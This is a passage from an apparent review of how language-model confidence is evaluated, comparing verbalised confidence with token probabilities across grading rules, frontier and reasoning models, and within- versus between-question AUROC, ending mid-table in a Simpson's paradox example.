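Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that this happens with answer length. They applied seven grading rules to the same four datasets and four models, and the ranking of eight confidence methods changed with the rule. Some rules based on word overlap penalise long answers, and so does the plain product of token probabilities. The product therefore predicts both the model's mistakes and the grader's. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, did well under several of these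 rules but came last when a language model did the grading.

Santilli and colleagues compared grading methods with human labels for 450 answers and found that language-model graders agreed with people best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher could choose a grading rule to improve a favoured method's ranking. The short answers and the length-normalised token score leave less room for this bias, which may partly explain the small AUROC changes in the 20 settings.

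### Giving the model an answer to rate

In a separate test, Kim and Kang measured how verbalised confidence changes with the answer. They put an answer after "Guess:" in the model's reply, without telling the model where the answer came from, and let the model write only the probability. Inserting the model's own answer changed its average confidence by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself had little effect.

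On average, models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave the reference answer higher confidence in about 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. They could reject obviously unsuitable answers, with confidence averaging 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question.

The margin is small partly because the comparison included only questions that another model had answered wrongly. The tested models answered 23.6% of these questions correctly. A model that can't answer a question is unlikely to recognise the correct answer reliably, so the margin might be larger on questions that the model can answer.

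The wording of an answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list, although both were correct. They gave the plausible wrong answer 0.019 more confidence than that alternative. The main form is closer to how the models write, so their confidence may depend partly on how familiar the text is.

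On questions the model had got wrong, its confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the reference answer. The model may have recognised its own work, or whatever led it to write the answer may also have raised its confidence in it.

However, a model's confidence can depend on whether the answer appears to be its own. In the MMLU test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving an answer from the user's message to the model's reply raised P(True), written percentages (by 0.181 on average) and confidence expressed in phrases (by 0.268). Kim and Kang put all the answers they supplied in the model's reply, which may have raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, leaving less room for a difference between them.

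Other studies also found that verbalised confidence depends little on the answer. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible confidence rating. These probabilities were often nearly the same for different answers. Some of the answers may have differed only in wording, in which case similar ratings would be appropriate.

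Xia and colleagues grouped answers by meaning to avoid this problem. They measured how much more a confidence score varied between answers with different meanings than among answers with the same meaning. The result was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA for verbalised confidence, and 0.17 and 0.20 for the token score. Verbalised confidence may score lower partly because models use a narrow range of numbers.

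These findings can be reconciled with evidence that models evaluate an answer before rating it, because Kumaran and colleagues describe that evaluation as a judgement of how well the question and answer fit together. A plausible wrong answer can fit the question well, while an answer to a different question does not.

Training can make confidence ratings depend more on the answer. Seo and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers to the same TriviaQA question, one right and one wrong, and rewarded higher confidence in the right one. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.770 on TriviaQA and from 0.508 to 0.692 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. For Gemma, however, ConfTuner reached a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than their method (0.827 against 0.774) without training on such pairs.

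### Replications that change the prompt and the dataset

Suppose one study scores TriviaQA answers after a bare question and gets an AUROC of 0.57. A second study scores SciQ answers in a prompt that asks for short answers and gets 0.75. The prompt alone could account for the difference, so these results don't show that token probabilities work better for science than for trivia.

Testing both prompts on both datasets would separate the two effects. For token scores, researchers can do this with little compute by rescoring answers they have already collected. This is harder for verbalised confidence because a new prompt usually changes the answers too. In the test with two sets of answers, 59.5% of the answers differed between the confidence prompt and the answer-only instruction, so a change in AUROC could come from the confidence values, the answers or both.

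For example, Cacioli's two TriviaQA results for Llama 3 8B differ by about as much as the average effect of changing the prompt in the 20 settings. A different prompt could therefore explain the difference, although the grading may also have differed.

Kim and Kang propose that studies report these items. The last column gives evidence from their tests. In that column, "the difference" means the difference between the two signals.

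| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | Two prompts gave different answers to 59.5% of questions |
| Scored answer | Confirmation that the token score and label refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead changed the ECE difference by 0.224 in the generating prompt |
| Scoring context | The full prompt and chat template, and where the answer starts | Changed the difference by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC |
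| Token aggregation | How the study combined token probabilities | Using only the first token changed the difference by 0.054–0.060 in ECE and 0.026–0.070 in AUROC |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and answer format | Changed the difference by 0.005–0.181 in ECE and 0.027–0.033 in AUROC |
| Measures | A ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE | After the bare question, the token score had the better average ECE and verbalised confidence the better average AUROC |
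| ECE method | The formula and bins | Changed the ECE difference by 0.004–0.027 |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the difference, computed on the same answers | Five of 13 apparent AUROC flips were not statistically clear |
| Supplied answer | The source and exact wording of any answer given to the model to rate | Two correct wordings differed by 0.114 in confidence |

Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own is an especially misleading mistake because it can make the token score look better. In the generating prompt, it raised the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. Models tend to give the reference a high probability when their own answer agrees with it, but a user asking a new question has no reference to score.

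When a model rates its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced them. Their evidence supports this for short factual answers in English, mostly from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested no closed models or long answers. They used only one verbalised prompt, though a version with a scale from 0 to 100 gave similar results. String matching may also have mislabelled some answers.

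They also didn't test models that reason before answering. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains that such a model can give the tokens of its final answer a high probability based on the reasoning before them, even when that reasoning is wrong. Researchers also have to decide whether to include the probabilities of the reasoning tokens in the score, and reading the score in the prompt that generated the answer doesn't settle this.

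## Frontier and reasoning models: verbalised confidence by subject and by difficulty

Kim and Kang's comparison needed token probabilities. When a commercial model doesn't provide them, users have to rely on verbalised confidence, and developers publish little about how reliable it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

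### Thirty-three models on 1,500 exam questions

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 1,500 MMLU questions to 33 models from six companies. Cacioli sorted 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects into six areas and drew 250 questions from each area. Each question went into a new conversation. The prompt asked for the letter of the answer and then the model's confidence that it was correct, from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty), but did not ask for any reasoning.

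Over all the questions, AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than guessing, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Subject area | Mean AUROC, 33 models | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 | 0.847 | 0.818 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 | 0.818 | 0.778 |
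| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 | 0.873 | 0.747 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 | 0.704 | 0.640 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 | 0.758 | 0.649 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 | 0.743 | 0.539 |

Confidence predicted correctness best in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. After correction for 15 comparisons, the only reliable differences were between applied subjects and every other area except factual recall.

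The models' confidence worked best in applied subjects even though these had the lowest average accuracy (82.8%), so easy questions don't explain the result. Cacioli suggests that answers in law or medicine depend on specific facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, while a model can get a formal problem wrong through a series of plausible steps. The study doesn't test this. Mixing easy and hard subjects in one area could also raise its AUROC by itself. The six areas are loose groupings, since subjects in the same area were no more alike in AUROC than subjects in different areas.

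The corrected version of the study reports an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-oss-120B, based on 518 answers. The first version reported 0.530 and treated it as a distinct kind of failure. In that version, the program that read the replies had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which happened in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies. The corrected version leaves these replies out.

### Splitting the questions in half

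In the table, Opus 4.6's confidence is much more informative on social questions (AUROC 0.873) than on humanities questions (0.704). To test whether such differences are real, Cacioli randomly split the questions into two halves and calculated every AUROC separately in each, since a real difference should appear in both.

Overall AUROC was consistent between the halves, with a correlation of 0.868 across the 33 models. For the subject profiles, Cacioli correlated each model's six AUROCs from one half with its six from the other, and the median correlation was only 0.157. In a separate calculation with 100 splits, the median was 0.076, and 58% of the models had a positive correlation, compared with about half expected from pure noise. Many of the apparent subject differences within a single model are therefore noise.

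The profiles are unreliable because good models make few mistakes. Opus 4.6 got 95.1% of the questions right, which leaves about 12 wrong answers per area. If one of those 12 moved from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top, the area's AUROC would drop by 0.083, almost as much as the 0.095 gap between the best and worst areas in the 33-model averages.

Averaging over models cancels much of this noise. In all 50 splits, applied subjects had a higher average AUROC than formal and scientific subjects in both halves. A user can reasonably expect a confidence cut-off to be less informative for physics than for law, but the study is not a reliable guide to which subjects have the least informative confidence scores for a particular model.

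The 0.868 is high partly because the models differ so much, with four Gemma 3 models between 0.498 and 0.565 and eight Claude models between 0.708 and 0.806. It also shows only that the results hold for other MMLU questions with the same prompt. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROCs on that test had a rank correlation of zero with their MMLU AUROCs, though the two tests differed in questions as well as format.

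### Why newer models have higher AUROCs

A new model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor because it gives its mistakes lower confidence, or because it no longer makes its predecessor's confident mistakes. To separate the two, Cacioli checked how the newer model did on the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model also made fewer mistakes, answering 82.6% of those questions correctly. But it got 32 questions wrong that the older one had got right, and its average confidence on these was still high, at 90.8.

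AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes. On the questions that Opus 4.5 still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2, which Cacioli takes as a sign of better self-monitoring. But confidence fell about as much on the questions it corrected, from 85.7 to 77.9. Opus 4.5 seems to have become more cautious about hard questions, rather than better at telling which of its answers to them are wrong.

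### ConfidenceBench

MMLU has been public for years, so models may have seen its questions in training. To avoid this, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 new, private multiple-choice questions. A quarter are about spatial reasoning, a quarter require exact calculation, a quarter ask for a specific word in a well-known book, and the rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The study tested 15 models, counting GPT-5 three times for its three levels of reasoning effort, and asked each for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100.

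Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of its answers correct. Its Brier score was 0.103, the same to three decimal places as that of Claude Opus 4.6. The paper calls Claude the best calibrated model based on this score, so its claim that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated rests on a difference of less than 0.001.

The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. (The published accuracies for the four types of question average 66%, but this makes little difference here.) Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always states 70.5% confidence would score 0.208, so the tester roughly halved that score by varying their confidence between questions. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, and its actual score of 0.103 is only 28% lower, so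 Gemini matched the tester largely by being right more often.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses every answer and always states 25% confidence. A model can score worse than this guesser even if it is perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so these results don't show whether more reasoning improved the confidence itself.

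### Confidence after long reasoning

Reasoning models can state their confidence at the end of a long chain of reasoning. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than earlier models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But the earlier models differed from o3 and o4-mini in many ways besides reasoning.

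*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for its ordinary counterpart, GLM-4. Their accuracies were almost the same (82.4% and 81.4%), so fewer mistakes can't explain the improvement. In other pairs, reasoning mainly corrected the level of confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5, but its AUROC was only 0.013 higher.

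Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence. As the reasoning went on, calibration improved steadily in reasoning models but not in ordinary ones. Calibration got worse when they removed the passages where a model considers alternatives or goes back on a step. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, while the gains for factual recall were modest.

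In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the answer options. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and the model chose the closest one. They call this an unearned advantage. The difference in confidence does help users judge answers to multiple-choice questions, but it disappears when there are no options.

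*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of difficulty. The table shows its results for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, V3 | Accuracy, R1 | ECE, V3 | ECE, R1 | AUROC, V3 | AUROC, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.0% | 68.0% | 0.570 | 0.136 | 0.798 | 0.942 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 50.0% | 89.3% | 0.389 | 0.081 | 0.696 | 0.908 |
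| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 48.5% | 68.7% | 0.354 | 0.082 | 0.719 | 0.793 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 39.3% | 60.3% | 0.427 | 0.160 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 52.4% | 53.5% | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 21.4% | 29.7% | 0.515 | 0.324 | 0.695 | 0.705 |

R1 ranked its answers much better in mathematics and logic, where a model can check its work, but hardly better on questions of fact. The AIME figure comes from only 60 problems, each answered five times. Some of the drop in ECE reflects higher accuracy.

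Small reasoning models were worse calibrated than ordinary ones on obscure facts. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had an ECE of 0.719 on SimpleQA, against 0.625 for Qwen2.5-14B. This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' TriviaQA results, but the two models answered different sets of questions. Over the two factual datasets, the ordinary 14B model declined to answer 1,136 questions and the reasoning model only 102. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, so the reasoning model's figure includes many questions that the ordinary model skipped, and these were probably harder.

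### Harder problems, nearly the same confidence

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that when problems got harder, one reasoning model's confidence fell much less than its success rate. From Math500 to the harder MinervaMath, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 39.1%, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

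This was after training meant to improve its confidence. The reward for each response was

$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81 points, while one with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01. The training lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC.

Wang and colleagues blame the confidence the model starts with. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. For a fixed answer, let $\pi_i$ be the probability of writing confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for it and $J$ the average reward over all the values. The training signal for that value's logit $\eta_i$ is then

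$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

If a model writes "0.3" once in a thousand responses, the factor $\pi_i$ is 0.001, so the push towards 0.3 is tiny even when 0.3 would be the best value.

Their remedy is to train the model on example responses first, with equal numbers at each confidence level. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's label, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

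In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same clustering in models trained with similar rewards. These models in effect used fewer than ten confidence values. Fan, Gao and colleagues instead train the relative probability of two reserved tokens to replace the written number, and this probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who compared different models on the same questions, whereas Wang and colleagues compared one model on two sets of questions. A reasoning model's confidence can be better than an ordinary model's and still fall far too little when the problems get harder.

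### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether verbalised confidence estimates correctness. In his experiment, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, without any hint of what comes next. Later it sees its answer again and either commits to sending it to a fictitious user or replaces it with "I don't know". For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs on the same answers. One measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other measures how well it separates the answers the model kept from those it withdrew.

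In four models that answered without reasoning, confidence ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. Ratings from four reasoning models also predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 tests, by a median of 0.16, on questions ranging from obscure facts to Humanity's Last Exam.

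This difference doesn't prove much by itself. If a model withdraws every answer rated below some cut-off, the rating will predict the decision almost perfectly, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that a linear fit could predict from the token probability. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the part of the token probability that the rating could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

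In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe on the activations just after the answer also predicted whether the model would later withdraw it, with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet read anything about withdrawing answers. A similar probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations towards low confidence, along a direction associated with the confidence ratings but not with the token probabilities, made the model withdraw more answers.

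Kumaran concludes that the ratings mainly express readiness to commit to an answer. His evidence does show that they contain something that token probabilities lack and that has little to do with whether the answer is correct. But this could also be a mistaken belief about correctness. Someone who sincerely believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia would rate that answer highly and stand by it. Their belief would pass Kumaran's test too, because it would predict whether they commit to the answer but not whether the answer is correct.

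Under either reading, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right. It is still some evidence of correctness, and for reasoning models it may be the best available. Reasoning models' ratings predicted correctness better than the answer's token probability did in 4 of 7 tests, and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows that token scores are much weaker when all the answers are to the same question.

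### Models from autumn 2026

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests some of the newest models on questions about land changes shown in satellite images. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
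| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

The five newest models in the table rank their answers about equally well but use the confidence scale very differently. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would keep more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and almost none of Opus 5.5's, so each model needs its own cut-off.

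Some of these models also lower their confidence a great deal on a very hard task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 14.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time, with an average of 13.9%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5% of the time but averaged 43% confidence. The task is obviously difficult, so it is an easier test of caution than two sets of mathematics problems that look alike.

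Recent models can still give nearly constant confidence ratings. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were correct.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better at predicting its success on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version to choose open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. It then attempted 87 of them, and its probabilities distinguished the ones it settled from the ones it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714. That is a fair result for predictions made before any attempt, especially since the model had already left out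 the conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge which text a teenager wrote, and found almost no relation between their confidence and their correctness. The correlation was 0.119 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Few other papers report a correlation coefficient across answers.

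## Telling easy questions from right answers

In most of the experiments so far, a model answered each question once, so its right and wrong answers were to different questions. A confidence signal can then get a high AUROC by being high for easy questions and low for hard ones, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. To test whether it can, researchers need several answers to each question.

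### Pairs within and between questions

A pooled AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs that the right answer wins when the answers to many questions are put together. Some of these pairs consist of two answers to the same question, and the rest consist of answers to two different questions. Let $N_w$ be the number of pairs within questions and $N_b$ the number between questions, and let $A_w$ and $A_b$ be the AUROCs for each kind of pair alone. The right answer wins $N_wA_w+N_bA_b$ of the $N_w+N_b$ pairs, so

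$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda A_w+(1-\lambda)A_b,\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_w}{N_w+N_b}$$

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard question right once. Every answer to the easy question has a score of 1, and every answer to the hard question has a score of 0.

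| Pairs | Number of pairs | Wins for the right answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers to the same question | 18 | 9 (all ties) | 0.5 |
| Right answer to the easy question, wrong answer to the hard one | 81 | 81 | 1 |
| Right answer to the hard question, wrong answer to the easy one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the score can't help anyone choose among the ten answers to either question. Any predictor that uses only the question, such as P(IK), also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among answers to the same question.

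The weight $\lambda$ is small in any test of normal size. With $Q$ questions and the same number of answers to each, $\lambda$ is at most $1/Q$, and it is smaller if the questions differ in difficulty. With 100 questions, at least 99% of the pairs compare answers to different questions, however many answers the researchers draw per question. With one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC from such a test, however high, can't show by itself that a signal contains information about the particular attempt.

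Researchers who use confidence to choose among answers to one question noticed this problem earlier. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence. The more confident answer was right more often when the gap in confidence was wider.

### Five reasoning models

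Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of pair in five reasoning models. They drew 512 replies to each of 258 questions: 30 from AIME 2024, 30 from AIME 2025 and 198 from GPQA-Diamond. Their main score, the logit gap, is the highest logit minus the twentieth highest at each token, averaged over the whole reply, including the reasoning. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Within questions | Between questions | Pooled |
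|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Mean | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs contained replies to different questions, so the pooled AUROC is almost the same as the between-question AUROC. A reader couldn't tell from Gemma 4 26B's pooled AUROC of 0.763 that the score was useless for choosing among that model's replies to the same question.

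The AUROC of 0.583 gives more weight to questions with many pairs of right and wrong answers. Weighting each question equally raises it to 0.615. Zhou and colleagues also tried three other scores based on token probabilities. The AUROC was higher between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of these.

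Another score, the maximum log probability, is close to a length-normalised token score but uses the most probable token at each step, whether or not the model picked it. Its AUROC was 0.699 between questions but only 0.507 within them. For Gemma 4 26B, the within-question AUROC was 0.416, so wrong replies tended to score higher than right ones to the same question.

One reason may be that these averages depend on the kind of text a reply contains. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher scores than ordinary words. A reply with more calculation can therefore have a higher average even if the calculation is wrong.

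Part of the advantage between questions comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Such questions provide no right–wrong pairs for the within-question comparison, but they are probably the easiest to rank against other questions. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with both right and wrong replies, about two thirds of the total. They used a concordance index, the chance that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often also has the higher average score. The index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its remaining lead over the within-question AUROC of 0.615 could be due to chance (95% interval −0.007 to 0.112). So over the full range of questions, the logit gap is much better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question, but perhaps only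 slightly better among questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Information about difficulty also appears earlier in the reply. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the logit gap ranked questions almost as well as over the whole reply (0.723 against 0.740), but early tokens were close to useless for ranking replies to the same question. The best AUROC within questions, 0.651, came from the last 5% of the reply. One would expect this if most replies to a question start similarly and the mistakes come later.

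### Predicting success from difficulty alone

Bulut studied a model's internal activations and token probabilities, and did not test verbalised confidence. Earlier studies had trained probes on these signals to predict whether a reasoning model would reach the right answer, and reported AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut asked how well one could predict this without looking at the reply.

The difficulty proxy in this test is the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. On public data from DeepSeek-R1, it predicted whether an attempt was right with an AUROC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. It works because two attempts at the same problem usually have the same result. A user couldn't calculate this proxy for a new question, since it requires marked answers, but it shows that an AUROC can be this high without any information from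 the reply.

Bulut then reconstructed a result from David (2025), in which a probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of the reply. Bulut used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, each with 256 publicly available replies.

| Predictor | Data | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty proxy, DeepSeek-R1 | 192,315 replies to 91,573 problems | 0.873 | 0.870–0.876 |
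| Probe after four tokens, pooled | 1,024 replies to 128 problems | 0.849 | 0.735–0.919 |
| Probe after four tokens, within problems | 5,632 replies to 22 problems | 0.496 | 0.466–0.527 |
| Difficulty proxy on the pooled MATH replies | 1,024 replies to 128 problems | 0.981 | 0.955–0.991 |

When results were pooled across problems, the probe seemed to predict the result of an attempt surprisingly well. Within problems it did no better than chance, as one would expect, because four tokens contain little information about how a long solution will end.

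The within-problem test covers only the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong replies. Bulut also had to recompute the activations with a compressed copy of the model, so a weak signal could have been lost. The copy's most probable token matched the recorded text 90.6% of the time. The pooled interval is wide because there were only 128 problems.

Bulut trained the probe on differences between problems, which may also have caused it to miss a signal. In a check added after the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training, so the probe could learn only from differences between replies to the same problem. The AUROC was still at chance after four tokens (0.490) and reached only 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, all of which had few wrong replies. In two of these, the wrong replies were four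 to six times shorter than the right ones, which suggests that the model had sometimes answered without reasoning.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a stronger signal of the same sort. On 73 pairs of a right and a wrong reply to the same question, its probe of activations partway through the reply had an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). Token probabilities and features of the question picked the right reply in only 52% of pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong reply stated its answer first in 185. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, so it may have detected that a reply was about to answer too soon rather than that it was mistaken.

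### Question-only baselines

Most datasets of confidence scores contain one answer per question, so nobody can calculate a within-question AUROC from them. Researchers can instead build a predictor of correctness from the question alone and measure how much adding the confidence signal improves it.

Bulut did this with two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, using an analysis fixed in advance. The baseline predicted success from each problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts such as its length, and which of the two models was answering. It reached an AUROC of 0.828. Adding fifteen measures of token probabilities and activations over the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.853. The test set had only 33 attempts, so the 95% interval for the improvement was wide, from −0.054 to 0.167. Because that range includes both no benefit and a fairly large one, Bulut's within-problem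 test is much stronger evidence.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports similarly small differences for factual questions. Across all questions, a probe on a model's activations was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best baseline built from the prompt. On obscure facts alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline. Both differences are within the noise. The paper argues that a model must represent its decision to refuse or to make up an answer, because the model itself makes that decision. The model need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

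The strength of such a test depends on the baseline. If the baseline measures difficulty badly, a confidence signal can beat it just by measuring difficulty better. If the baseline includes information that no user has, such as a label marking the question as obscure, a confidence signal that adds nothing to the baseline could still be useful in practice.

Verbalised confidence has done better in a test of this kind. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, and compared a model's right and wrong attempts only among questions of equal difficulty. Verbalised confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models.

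This is good evidence that verbalised confidence reflects more than how hard a question is for other models. But the measure of difficulty has only four levels (none, one, two or three models), so questions at the same level can still differ a lot. Some may also be hard for one model and easy for the other three. The pairs still compare different questions, so an AUROC of 0.74 doesn't show that a model can recognise its own wrong answer among several to the same question. Xia and colleagues found that verbalised confidence varies little between different answers to a question, which suggests that recognising the wrong one would be much harder.

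### Simpson's paradox across datasets

The same formula applies when the groups are datasets instead of questions, as in the 2022 figure that pools P(True) over five datasets. Pooling can reverse the ranking of two signals.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right on an easy dataset and 20 of 100 on a hard one. The table shows two sets of invented confidences.

| Confidence | Signal A | Signal B |
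|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset, right answers | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Easy dataset, wrong answers | 0.9 | 0.4 |
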